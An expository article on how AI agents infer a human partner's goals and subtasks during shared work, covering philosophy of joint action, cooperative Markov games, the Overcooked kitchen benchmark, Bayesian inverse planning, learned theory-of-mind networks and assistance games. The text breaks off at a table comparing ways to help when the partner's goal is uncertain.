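# Conveying intent to AI agents through joint activity

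## What conveying intent through joint activity means

Conveying intent through joint activity means working alongside an artificial agent that estimates what the person wants from the work itself instead of from a request. People who work side by side learn a good deal about what the other wants in the same way. Intent is whatever the person is trying to bring about, from the next small step to the final result, together with any limits on how to get there. Joint activity is work in which two or more parties act in the same environment and each one's best action depends on what the other does. The other party, human or artificial, is the partner.

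Two cooks share a kitchen but cannot talk, perhaps because the extractor fan is too loud. One is new today and watches the other. He might learn that her next action is to turn left, so he should step back. He might learn that her current subtask is filling the pot, so the two onions on the board are about to go into it. He might learn her final goal, which could be onion soup for six tonight or a stock to freeze. He might also learn her standing limits, the rules that apply whatever she is cooking, such as "never use that knife".

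The new cook learns these four things at very different speeds by watching. If he guesses her next action wrong, he finds out a second later. Her final goal can stay unclear for a long time, because soup and stock start the same way. Limits are the hardest to learn, because the evidence for a limit is something that doesn't happen. A cook who never touches the knife may have a rule about it, or she may have had nothing to cut. The new cook could watch all evening without learning which, and then find out when he picks up the knife and she grabs his wrist.

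Sometimes an observer can't learn what a person intends because the person hasn't decided yet. The philosopher Michael Bratman (2022) points out in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that human plans are typically partial. For example, he can plan to visit his sister in Boston next month without yet deciding how he will get from the airport to her house. An observer trying to work out which pot a cook will use for the second batch may be looking for a decision the cook hasn't made.

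### Reading intent and showing it

When a cook reaches for a third onion, a new cook working with her can infer her intent, but she would reach for it even if she were alone. If she then sets the onion down right beside his hand, she is deliberately showing him her intent.

In *Coordinating with each other in a material world*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2005) uses "signal" only for actions by which people mean things for others. Part of his evidence is videotape of pairs assembling a TV stand. He divides their work into the basic joint activity (one holds the side piece while the other attaches the top) and the coordinating joint activity, the communication through which they settle who takes part, in what role, doing what, when and where. Some of this communication is wordless. Ann finishes with the screwdriver and lays it on the table halfway between herself and Burton, which means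 it is for whoever needs it, and 2.2 seconds later he picks it up and starts on a screw of his own. In another pair, Sam puts the screwdriver next to Ted, which means it is for Ted, who takes it immediately. According to Clark, partners interpret a placement as direct preparation for the next step of the activity.

People can also convey intent by changing how they do something they were going to do anyway, which Clark calls manifesting an action. For example, two amateur pianists twice failed to start a passage together. On the third try, one of them raised his hands 18 cm and dropped them in a deliberately stylized way, and the two struck the keys in unison.

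The line between reading a person's intent from her actions and being shown it is blurry. Clark's Lego builders worked from a partner's instructions. Betty, whose partner could see her workspace, fetched a blue block and placed it in silence. Ben worked behind a screen and needed 16 words to keep his partner equally well informed. Clark counts Betty's action as a signal because she knew her partner could see it. An artificial agent has to make the same distinction when a person puts an onion on the counter. The placement is evidence about the agent's share of the work if she put the onion there for the agent, but not if she only wanted her hands free.

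Most of these people talked, and the silent passages come in the middle of conversation. The TV-stand pairs also knew from the start what they were building. So the tapes are good evidence that people can use placement and timing to settle who does what, but they don't provide evidence that two silent partners could have worked out what to build.

### What makes an activity joint

Bratman asks what acting together takes beyond mutual adjustment. People on a crowded sidewalk respond to each other in complicated ways and avoid colliding, and they still aren't walking together (the example is Margaret Gilbert's). For two people travelling to Boston he adds five conditions:

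1. Each intends that the two of them make the trip.
2. Each intends that it come about partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of the car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans mesh and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Other things equal, each one's intention lasts if, and only if, the other's does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

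The third condition matters a lot in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates it with two people who both intend to paint the house, but one intends to paint it green all over and the other purple, so they don't share an intention to paint it. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists three features of what Bratman, in earlier writing, called shared cooperative activity: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support.

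On one view of child development, joint action helps explain how children come to understand minds. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, objects that sharing intentions in Bratman's sense already requires much of that understanding. He offers an account of a less demanding kind of joint action alongside Bratman's. Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, and allows that other psychological mechanisms could play the same role. Engineers generally require less than either philosopher. If joint activity requires only that each party's best action depends on the other's, the people on the sidewalk are engaged in it.

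The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from John Searle in which rain starts in a park and everyone runs to a central shelter. On another day, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Searle uses the two cases to argue that the difference lies in the participants' intentions. An observer can't tell the cases apart from the movements alone and needs other information, such as whether it is raining.

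In psychology, the corresponding idea is shared intentionality. *Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) proposed that the main difference between human thinking and that of other animals is a capacity for working together on shared goals and intentions. It argued that this capacity requires both a powerful ability to read intentions and a motivation to share psychological states with others. The claim about other species is disputed, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports comparative studies that point to similar abilities in chimpanzees and orangutans. According to the same entry, a joint goal requires that each participant has the goal of acting together and that they know in common ground that they both have it. Each then coordinates their own role with their partner's.

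Clark's *Using Language* (1996) defines a proposition *p* as common ground for a group when there is some basis *b* such that everyone in the group has information that *b* holds, *b* indicates to everyone that everyone has this information, and *b* indicates to everyone that *p*. For example, two cooks can see each other looking at a pot with two onions in it. This scene is the basis, and if both know the recipe calls for three, it is common ground that the pot needs one more. Every joint action adds to the group's common ground.

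People can be wrong about their common ground, because each has only a belief about it. Clark imagines himself on a beach with his son, examining a shell that one of them takes for a snail shell and the other for a conch. Each thinks they agree until one of them later mentions "the snail shell". Clark also notes that a basis for common ground can be strong evidence for one thing and weak evidence for another. Looking at the shell together is excellent evidence that both know it is there, but poor evidence that both know it is six years old. Similarly, in the kitchen, seeing the onion in her hand establishes what she is holding but gives almost no evidence about her rule on knives.

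### The cooperative Markov game

To build an agent, researchers need the situation in a form a computer can work with. The usual one is the cooperative Markov game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, define it for any number of players under the name multi-agent Markov decision process. For two cooks it is

$$G = \langle S, A_1, A_2, \mathcal{T}, R \rangle$$

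*S* is the set of states, each a complete description of the kitchen, including where the cooks stand, what they hold, and what is in each pot. $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the sets of actions available to each cook. $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ is the probability that state *s* turns into state *s'* when the cooks take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the same time. The reward $R(s)$ is a number that measures how good state *s* is. Both cooks receive the same reward, which makes the game cooperative.

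A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Write $\pi_1(a_1 \mid s)$ for the human's policy and $\pi_2(a_2 \mid s)$ for the agent's. What both want to be large is the expected total reward over the *h* steps of the game:

$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{h} R(s_t)\right]$$

*J* depends on both policies, so an agent's policy has no score of its own, only a score with a given partner. From the agent's side, the kitchen changes according to

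$$\mathcal{T}_{\pi_1}(s' \mid s, a_2) = \sum_{a_1} \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

which has the human's habits built into it. A new partner therefore changes how the world responds to everything the agent does, even though the walls and the pots are where they were.

A wrong guess about the other player does more harm in joint activity than in chess. Carroll and colleagues compare two tiny games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8, which requires the human's best reply. When the human blunders, the team gets 1, the worst result available.

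So far, we have assumed that both players see the whole state. Under partial observation, player *i* receives only an observation $o_i$, drawn with a probability that depends on the state, and the policy has to use the history of observations, $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i^1, \dots, o_i^t)$. For example, *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) gives each learning agent a view of seven by seven squares centred on itself, so the agent cannot see anything farther away. It also cannot see its partner's goal, and a larger view would not reveal it.

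### The Overcooked kitchen

The standard test environment is Overcooked-AI, which Carroll and colleagues built as a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks move on a grid. The only objects are onions, dishes and soups, and dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 timesteps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns the team 20 points, whoever carried it. At every timestep each cook moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or chooses "interact", whose effect depends on the square the cook is facing. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, a game lasts 400 timesteps. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also used 400 timesteps and ran them at five per second for human players, so a game took 80 seconds.

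There are five standard layouts. The last column is a judgement about which kind of intent a cook most needs to read in each.

| Layout | What makes it hard | Intent most at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a tight space and easily collide | Next action |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | Current subtask |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must coordinate to travel between opposite corners | Next action |
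| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | Current subtask |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them around it | Current subtask |

Subtasks are easy to separate in this kitchen because nearly all of them end with an "interact" action. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues use twelve, including picking up an onion from the dispenser, placing an onion on a counter, serving a soup, and a final one called "unknown". They say that people typically coordinate at this level when they play with each other.

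Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which an agent fails to read its human partner's subtask. The human is close to a dish dispenser and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs onions. The best division of labour is for the human to turn round and fill that pot while the agent delivers the soup. But anyone watching would guess that the human is about to pick up a plate. An agent that assumes the human will play perfectly will head for its own dish dispenser, so both will fetch a plate for the same soup.

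### A known goal and a hidden one

The human and the agent in that scene both start with the goal of serving soup, so they only have to work out who does what. The human players in the study by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues read an instruction page and then had to complete every step of serving a soup in a tutorial before they could continue. The designers train the agent on the 20-point reward, so its policy already reflects the goal when the first game starts.

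An assistance task is different because only the human knows the goal. The reward becomes $R(s; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for what the person wants, and the agent has to act without seeing $\theta$. The formal version is called an assistance game. Standard Overcooked is the special case in which $\theta$ has one value that everyone learned beforehand. A limit on what the agent may do can be modeled the same way, as a penalty that only the human knows about, but the standard kitchen has no knives or rules about them.

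An agent's success with a known goal doesn't show that it can succeed when the goal is hidden. Suppose its partner in Overcooked wants a row of onions left on the counter for tomorrow and no soup at all. An agent with an excellent Overcooked record will take her onions and cook them without bumping into her, and the ordinary scoring will rate the game a success. The part of the score that seems to reflect attention to the partner can also mislead. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues describe an "individual" strategy in which the agent fetches each onion and puts it straight into the pot. This strategy never reaches a top score, but it can achieve a moderate one with any partner, even if the agent infers nothing about what that partner is doing or wants.

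An agent could also infer a person's goal and still coordinate poorly with them. For example, it could identify the row of onions as the goal after two placements and still block the person's path to the dispenser.

Clark's Lego pairs are a human example of a hidden goal, because the director had a model that the builder was not allowed to see. Builders communicated a lot with their hands. One held a block just above a spot, in effect asking whether it belonged there, and the director answered, "Yeah, right in the center." But the director described what to build in words. As Clark describes it, the study varied whether the director could see the builder's workspace and left both free to talk, so it doesn't show how far they would have got in silence.

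Three lines of research deal with parts of this. Research on zero-shot coordination tests whether an agent can work well with a partner it has never worked with before, when both receive identical rewards. Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building one agent that can join unfamiliar teammates and adjust to them without prior agreement. Goal inference means working out what a partner wants from the partner's actions, usually by checking how well each candidate goal would explain them.

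*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) treats zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork. It lists the task among the inputs to the ad hoc problem, along with the description of the environment, and assumes that all teammates have a common objective. Teammates may also have side goals, as long as these don't conflict with the common task. Some of the methods in the survey, however, try to recognise which task a teammate is carrying out by measuring how inefficient the teammate's behaviour would be for each candidate task.

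## Inferring a partner's goal from their actions

A cook who walks to the onion crate is probably not making tomato soup, because the walk would be wasted effort. Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation by estimating, for each goal a person might have, how likely a roughly rational person with that goal would be to take the observed actions. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and looks for actions that reach it efficiently.

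Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed the method as an account of how people understand each other and tested it against human judgements. They describe it as reversing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle of rationality, the expectation that people tend to choose the most efficient way to get what they want, given what they believe. A closely related engineering method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) treats the two as essentially the same problem.

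### The calculation in order

An observer who wants to work out a cook's goal goes through six steps:

1. List the goals she might have, and give each a prior probability $P(g)$, which is how likely it is before she has moved.
2. Plan for each goal. For every action *a* she could take in the current state *s*, work out $Q_g(s,a)$, the expected cost of reaching goal *g* if she starts with that action. The cost can simply be the number of steps.
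3. Turn the costs into action probabilities, so that cheap actions are likely and expensive ones unlikely.
4. Watch what she does, and multiply each goal's probability by the probability of that action under that goal.
5. Normalise, which means dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.
6. Repeat from step 2 for her next action, with the new probabilities in place of the prior.

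Step 3 uses this formula:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

The denominator sums over all the actions open to her. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the observer expects her to choose the better action. At β = 0, she acts at random regardless of her goal, so the observer learns nothing about it from watching her. When β is large, she almost always takes the best action.

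Steps 4 to 6 are Bayes' rule, applied once per action. After *t* actions the posterior, meaning the updated probability of each goal, is

$$P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_k, g)$$

where ∝ means "proportional to", with the normalising still to do.

A finite β lets the observer attribute one odd step to distraction. If the observer instead assumed that people always take the most efficient action, a single step in the wrong direction would have probability zero under the cook's true goal. The product would then stay at zero, so the observer would rule out that goal no matter what she did later.

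### Onion soup or tomato soup

Suppose a cook wants to make either onion soup or tomato soup, and the new cook watching her gives each a prior of 0.5. She can step towards the onion crate or the tomato crate. The remaining cost is 3 after a step towards the crate she needs and 5 after a step towards the other. She steps towards the onions.

With β = 1, the probability of this step if she wants onion soup is

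$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3} + e^{-5}} \approx 0.88$$

If she wants tomato soup, the same step has a probability of about 0.12. The priors are equal, so the posterior for onion soup is 0.88. With β = 0.2, the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, so the posterior for onion soup is only 0.60.

Only the difference between the two costs matters, so counting the step itself, which would make them 4 and 6, would not change the answer. The difference is 2, so each step towards the onions multiplies the odds on onion soup by $e^{2\beta}$. After two such steps, the posterior is 0.98 with β = 1 and 0.69 with β = 0.2. If one unit of cost is one step, she reaches the crate on her fourth step, and an observer who assumes β = 0.2 is then still only 83% sure that her goal is onion soup.

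The prior matters too. If she has made tomato soup on four of the last five nights, the observer might give onion soup a prior probability of 0.2. One step towards the onions then raises it to 0.65 with β = 1, but only to 0.27 with β = 0.2. With β = 0.2, the observer would still think tomato soup more likely, even as she walks away from the tomatoes.

Both soups need a pot, so she is equally likely to fetch one under either goal. Multiplying by that probability and normalising leaves the posterior unchanged. Baker and colleagues give a restaurant example in which sending a line cook for two raw eggs is useful for both a frittata and a soufflé. Even an observer who knows the right β has to wait until the two recipes require different actions.

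### How closely it matches people's guesses

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. According to the cover story, the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. Each maze had three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the viewer rated how likely each goal was.

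The researchers compared the average ratings with four models. The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, and were calculated with a procedure that guards against overfitting.

| Model | What it assumes about the dot | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | It pursues one goal throughout | 0.82 |
| Subgoal | It may visit one other place on the way | 0.93 |
| Last move | It wants whatever it has just moved towards | 0.96 |
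| Changing goal | It occasionally switches goals | 0.97 |

The soup calculation above uses the fixed-goal model, which came last. When a dot made a detour, this model could only treat the detour as noise, so it fitted best with a low β of 0.5. The changing-goal model could explain the same path as a change of mind, and fitted best with β = 2. So a person may look irrational because they have a goal, or a sequence of goals, that the observer did not consider.

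The last-move rule did almost as well as the best model, even though it ignores the dot's earlier path. All four models made similar predictions in most trials, but they differed when the wall had a gap. In one such trial, the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, then moved in a direction that suited A and B equally. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The last-move rule gave A and B about equal ratings. When the dot then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely. In a second experiment, people judged in retrospect what a dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The fixed-goal model's correlation with people's judgements fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal model's reached 0.95.

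These correlations measure how closely the model matches people's guesses about paths the experimenters designed. They are good evidence that inverse planning describes how people read simple movements, but they don't show how often people or the model would correctly infer the goal of a real cook, who has more than three possible goals and may be responding to the person watching her.

### Whose actions count as evidence

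The dots had no partner, but an assistant in a kitchen acts alongside the person whose goal it is inferring, so it has to decide how to treat the record of its own actions.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, study a human who knows the goal and an assistant who doesn't. They model the human as having a joint plan π, which covers both what she will do and what she expects the assistant to do. Write $a^h$ for the human's actions and $a^r$ for the assistant's. Someone watching the pair from outside should learn from both:

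$$P(g, \pi \mid s_{1:T}, a^h_{1:T}, a^r_{1:T}) \propto P(g,\pi) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a^h_t, a^r_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

The assistant should use a different formula:

$$P(g, \pi \mid s_{1:T}, a^h_{1:T}, \mathrm{do}(a^r_{1:T})) \propto P(g,\pi) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

The full versions add one factor for what the human says and another for how the world responds to the actions. The second factor is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

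The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It marks a variable that the reasoner has set from outside, so its value is not evidence about its usual causes. A cook who finds the oven dial at 200 degrees learns something about what his partner is baking, but not if he turned the dial to 200 himself.

An assistant that uses the first formula can mistake its own inaction for evidence that the human wants no help. Suppose she is making either a salad, which she can manage alone, or a soup, for which she would expect the assistant to fetch dishes. At each step, the assistant waits with probability 0.9 under her salad plan and 0.2 under her soup plan (invented numbers). Unsure what to do, it waits for three steps while she washes her hands, which she would do under either plan. If it counts its own waiting as evidence, each step multiplies the odds on salad by 4.5,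 and after three steps it is 99% sure that she is making a salad and wants no help, even though she has given it no reason to think so. This confidence makes it keep waiting, which raises its confidence further. With the second formula, the probability of salad stays at 0.5.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier work on cooperative inference applied the first formula to observers who were participants themselves. They also explain the mistake without Pearl's notation. The assistant's actions come from its own policy rather than the human's plan, so they can't reveal what that plan is.

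The second formula still accounts for the effects of the assistant's actions, because the state $s_t$ includes everything the assistant has moved. If it sets a dish beside the pot and she pushes the dish away, her push counts fully as evidence about her goal.

The first formula works well for a real outsider. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used it in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) to infer which of four coloured gems behind locked doors a human and a robot were trying to reach together. At each step, their program multiplied each gem's weight by the probabilities of the human's action and the robot's action, then normalised the weights. 120 people judged the same scenes, and half of them also saw the human's instruction to the robot. With instructions included, the program's inferences correlated with people's at 0.96.

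### Who is doing which subtask

In Carroll and colleagues' scene with two plates for one soup, both players knew the goal, and the agent had to infer only its partner's subtask.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, adapted inverse planning to this problem and called the result Bayesian Delegation. Their kitchen is also inspired by Overcooked, but has tomatoes, lettuce, plates and knife stations. They define every subtask as a merge of two things, such as chopping a tomato by bringing an unchopped tomato and a knife to the same place. The agents can't communicate.

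A list of task allocations replaces the list of goals. With cooks *i* and *j* and subtasks $\mathcal{T}_1$ and $\mathcal{T}_2$, there are four: *i* does the first and *j* the second, they swap, both do the first, or both do the second. Each agent keeps a probability for every allocation *ta*. Given the history *H* of states and actions, it calculates

$$P(ta \mid H) \propto P(ta) \prod_{t} \prod_{i} P(a_{i,t} \mid s_t, \mathcal{T}_i)$$

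where $\mathcal{T}_i$ is the subtask that the allocation gives to cook *i*. The action probabilities come from planning for each subtask, with β = 1.3.

The prior assigns zero probability to any allocation that includes a subtask nobody can start yet, such as plating a tomato that is still whole. Among the remaining allocations, it gives more weight to those with quicker subtasks. The agent resets the prior whenever a subtask ends or a new one becomes possible.

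At every step, the agent picks the most probable allocation of subtasks and does its own part. If the cooks have different subtasks, the agent predicts where the other cook will go and plans around it. If they share a subtask, the agent plans as if it controlled both cooks, then carries out its own half of the plan. Pairs of agents planning this way discovered that they could pass food across a counter.

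Wang and colleagues tested the method on three recipes in each of three kitchens, running each combination 20 times with a limit of 100 timesteps. They compared it with four simpler agents. The table shows the average number of timesteps to finish a recipe, so lower is better.

| Agent | What it does | Two copies | Three copies | Paired with other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | Informed prior, updated from actions | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
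| Fixed Beliefs | Same prior, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Uniform Priors | Every possible allocation equally likely at first, then updated | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Divide and Conquer | Never lets two agents share a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | Does whatever it can finish fastest, ignoring the partner | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

The Fixed Beliefs agent learns nothing from its partner's actions, yet two copies of it were only about two timesteps slower than Bayesian Delegation. Most of Bayesian Delegation's advantage over the weaker agents in that test came from its prior, which captures which subtasks are possible and quick. Learning from partners' actions helped more with three agents, where the gap grew to about seven timesteps. It also helped when two agents made a salad in a kitchen divided down the middle. The salad can be assembled in three orders, and neither agent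 can finish it alone, so they have to settle on one order. Agents that didn't learn often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other holding lettuce, with neither putting its item down for the other.

The last column shows the condition most like working with a stranger. Bayesian Delegation and Uniform Priors are about half a timestep apart there, well within the statistical error. Bayesian Delegation did help weaker partners somewhat. Two Greedy agents needed 71 timesteps, while a Greedy agent with a Bayesian Delegation partner needed 59. But all the partners were programs, not people, and they worked from the same list of subtasks.

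Forty-five people took part, only as observers. They watched six scenes of two agents cooking and made 51 judgements each about who was doing what. Bayesian Delegation matched their answers better than the other four models, although the researchers had tuned β on data from this experiment. In one scene, an agent moves to put a chopped tomato on the counter. The agent could be on its way to plating the tomato or freeing its hands to chop the lettuce. After a few more timesteps, plating becomes the more likely explanation.

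Bayesian Delegation counts the agent's own actions as evidence, just as an outside observer would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection applies less strongly here because none of the cooks has a secret goal. They are trying to settle on one allocation, and each cook's actions affect which allocation the others infer. If a human partner privately knew what she wanted, an assistant that counted its own actions as evidence would again end up idle.

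The method also doesn't let an agent tell when it has finished its own part of a shared subtask. For example, an agent that has passed the lettuce across the divider can't work out that it should move on and let the other agent chop it.

### Learning to infer from recorded behaviour

All of these methods start with a planner that somebody wrote. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, asked whether a neural network could learn to model other agents from their behaviour alone. Theory of mind is the psychologists' name for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The researchers called their network a ToMnet, and it has three parts:

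- The character net turns an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that summarises what kind of agent it is.
- The mental state net does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The prediction net takes both summaries and the current state, and predicts the agent's next action, which object it will end up taking and where it will spend its time.

The network was trained on many different agents, so it learned to form an expectation about a new one quickly. What it learns about agents in general serves as the prior, and its summary of a particular agent serves as the posterior.

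In their test of goal inference, agents moved around 11-by-11 grids with random walls and four objects. Each agent had its own fixed preferences and planned perfectly. The network received only one move from each of up to ten of an agent's past episodes, and its predictions improved with more episodes. The researchers had not explicitly trained it to infer preferences, but when they plotted its summaries of 100 agents, each agent's preferred object was easy to identify.

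They then heavily penalized movement for a fifth of the agents, which generally made those agents take whatever was closest. After watching an agent go out of its way for a distant object, the network predicted that the agent would go for that object again from anywhere on the grid. After watching an agent take the nearest object, its prediction was less certain, because the agent might have liked the object or might just have been saving steps. Similarly, someone watching a cook use the onions beside her can't be sure whether she prefers those onions or is using them because they are close.

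A learned observer can also pick up habits that a planner would treat as noise. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a ToMnet on 120 neural-network agents and tested it on 120 others. Some agents were blind and walked until they hit a wall, and some could see nearby squares but had no memory. The ToMnet identified each agent's type. Among the agents without memory, it also separated those that followed walls on the right from those that followed walls on the left, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

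The network's predictions about new agents are biased towards the behaviour of the agents it was trained on. In a simpler experiment, the researchers sampled 1,000 agents from each of several populations, some with very predictable habits and some much more random. A network trained on one population predicted the behaviour of new agents from that population better than that of agents from another. Training on a mixture of two populations improved its predictions for both. None of these agents was human, and each acted alone in its maze, so the study provides evidence about interpreting behaviour but not about joint activity.

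*ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet to teams. It trains one network to predict what several kinds of teammate will do from different observers' viewpoints, and keeps updating its representation of each teammate from recent behaviour.

### What each approach needs in advance

Before an agent can use inverse planning in a new kitchen, somebody has to supply a list of possible goals, a prior, a value for β, and a planner with a model of how the kitchen works, but the agent doesn't need to have seen anyone cook there. A ToMnet needs no list of goals or planner, but it needs many recorded trajectories from agents similar to its future partner. These are easy to collect from thousands of simulated agents but hard to collect from human cooks, and a new partner may differ from every cook recorded.

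The two methods also differ in when they do most of their computation. Inverse planning has to plan for every possible goal as the person moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep this manageable by estimating action costs only around the current state, since computing them for every state and action would be intractable. Checking every goal is also feasible because their lists are short: four gems in one test environment and between 6 and 12 household tasks in the other. A trained network does most of its computation during training and answers quickly afterwards, which was one of Rabinowitz and colleagues' reasons for building one.

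*AGENT* (2021) compared a model that combines inverse planning with a physics simulation against an extended ToMnet, using a benchmark modelled on studies of infants. The inverse-planning model did better both when the physical layout changed within a familiar kind of scene and when the kind of scene was new. This favours inverse planning for an agent that will work in unfamiliar kitchens, provided the partner's goal is among those the agent considers.

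More recent work tries to reduce the amount of modeling done by hand. In *AutoToM* (2025), a program proposes a model of the person, including which beliefs and goals to consider, then runs inverse planning with that model and adjusts it when needed.

Researchers still write the list by hand when they want a quick and dependable method. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built an Overcooked agent in which a language model chooses the next task and a small Bayesian program tracks what the partner is doing. The program uses a fixed, hand-written list of skills, such as plating or washing. It has no access to how the partner makes decisions, so it works out what moves the agent itself would make for each skill and compares them with the partner's. Its prior comes from counting the skills the partner seems to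 have completed so far. All the partners were trained programs with different preferences.

Goel and colleagues' agent identified its partner's current skill correctly 79% of the time in an open kitchen, 71% in a ring-shaped one and 61% in one where neither cook could finish a dish alone. A comparison agent, ProAgent, was right about equally often but cooperated worse. In the open kitchen, even when its estimate of the partner was right, ProAgent chose or continued a task that didn't fit the partner's task 41% of the time. Goel and colleagues' agent, which drops its current task when the partner does something unexpected, made the same mistake 20% of the time.

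## Choosing how to help while the goal is uncertain

An agent that is 60% sure a cook wants onion soup still has to choose what to do while she works. It could fetch onions, do a job that any soup needs, ask her, or stay out of the way. The best choice depends on how likely each goal is, how bad a mistake would be, and what the agent could still find out.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition of the assistance game, for a human *H* and a robot *R*:

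$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The states, actions and transition probabilities work as in the cooperative Markov game. Θ is the set of things the human might want, and the reward *R* depends on θ, the one she does want. Both players know $P_0$, the prior over θ and the starting state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

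Both players see the state and each other's actions at every step, but only the human learns θ, at the start. The robot never observes the reward it is working for, so it has to estimate what counts as success from her actions.

In an assistance game, the robot always aims to get the human what she wants, and only its estimate of what she wants changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and correctly infers that she wants coffee. If the robot copied her reward instead, it would want coffee for itself rather than aim to get her some. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes that the human has a reason to act informatively, because she benefits when the robot is better informed.

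Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem with a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state. The robot can therefore act optimally using only the current state and its posterior over θ, without remembering everything the human has done.

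The single decision-maker in the proof is an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it has to give the human a rule that assigns an action to every θ she might have. With six actions and two soups there are 36 such rules at each step, and with ten recipes there are over 60 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also doesn't assume she is perfectly rational.

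The two players could follow the optimal pair of policies if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ, but a cook and an agent who have just met have made no such agreement. A more practical approach is to fix a model of how people behave and look for the robot policy that does best with it, though how well that policy works with real people depends on how accurate the model is.

### Fetching, hedging and asking

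A common shortcut avoids most of this planning. The agent works out what each action would cost under each possible goal, averages the costs using the posterior, and picks the action with the lowest average:

$$a^R = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a^h_{1:t})\, C_g(s_t, a)$$

Here $C_g(s_t, a)$ is the cost of the agent's action *a* if the human's goal is *g*.

The shortcut is exactly right when the agent will learn nothing more. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then works alone and never sees her act again. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ is the weight she puts on paperclips and 1 − θ the weight on staples, then 90 paperclips are worth 90θ and the mixture is worth 50. The robot should make only paperclips if its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below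 4/9, and the mixture in between.

A kitchen assistant does get more information, and can also seek it out. Suppose the cook is walking towards the onions and the assistant has time for one errand. It could fetch a second ingredient, which saves her 4 steps if it is right and adds 4 if it is wrong. Fetching a plate saves 2 steps whichever soup she is making. The assistant could also ask, perhaps by holding up an onion and waiting for a nod. Asking takes 1 step and then lets it fetch the right ingredient, for a net saving of 3.

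| Agent's choice | Steps saved if onion soup | Steps saved if tomato soup | Average at 60% onion soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch onions | 4 | −4 | 0.8 |
| Fetch tomatoes | −4 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Fetch a plate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then fetch the right ingredient | 3 | 3 | 3 |

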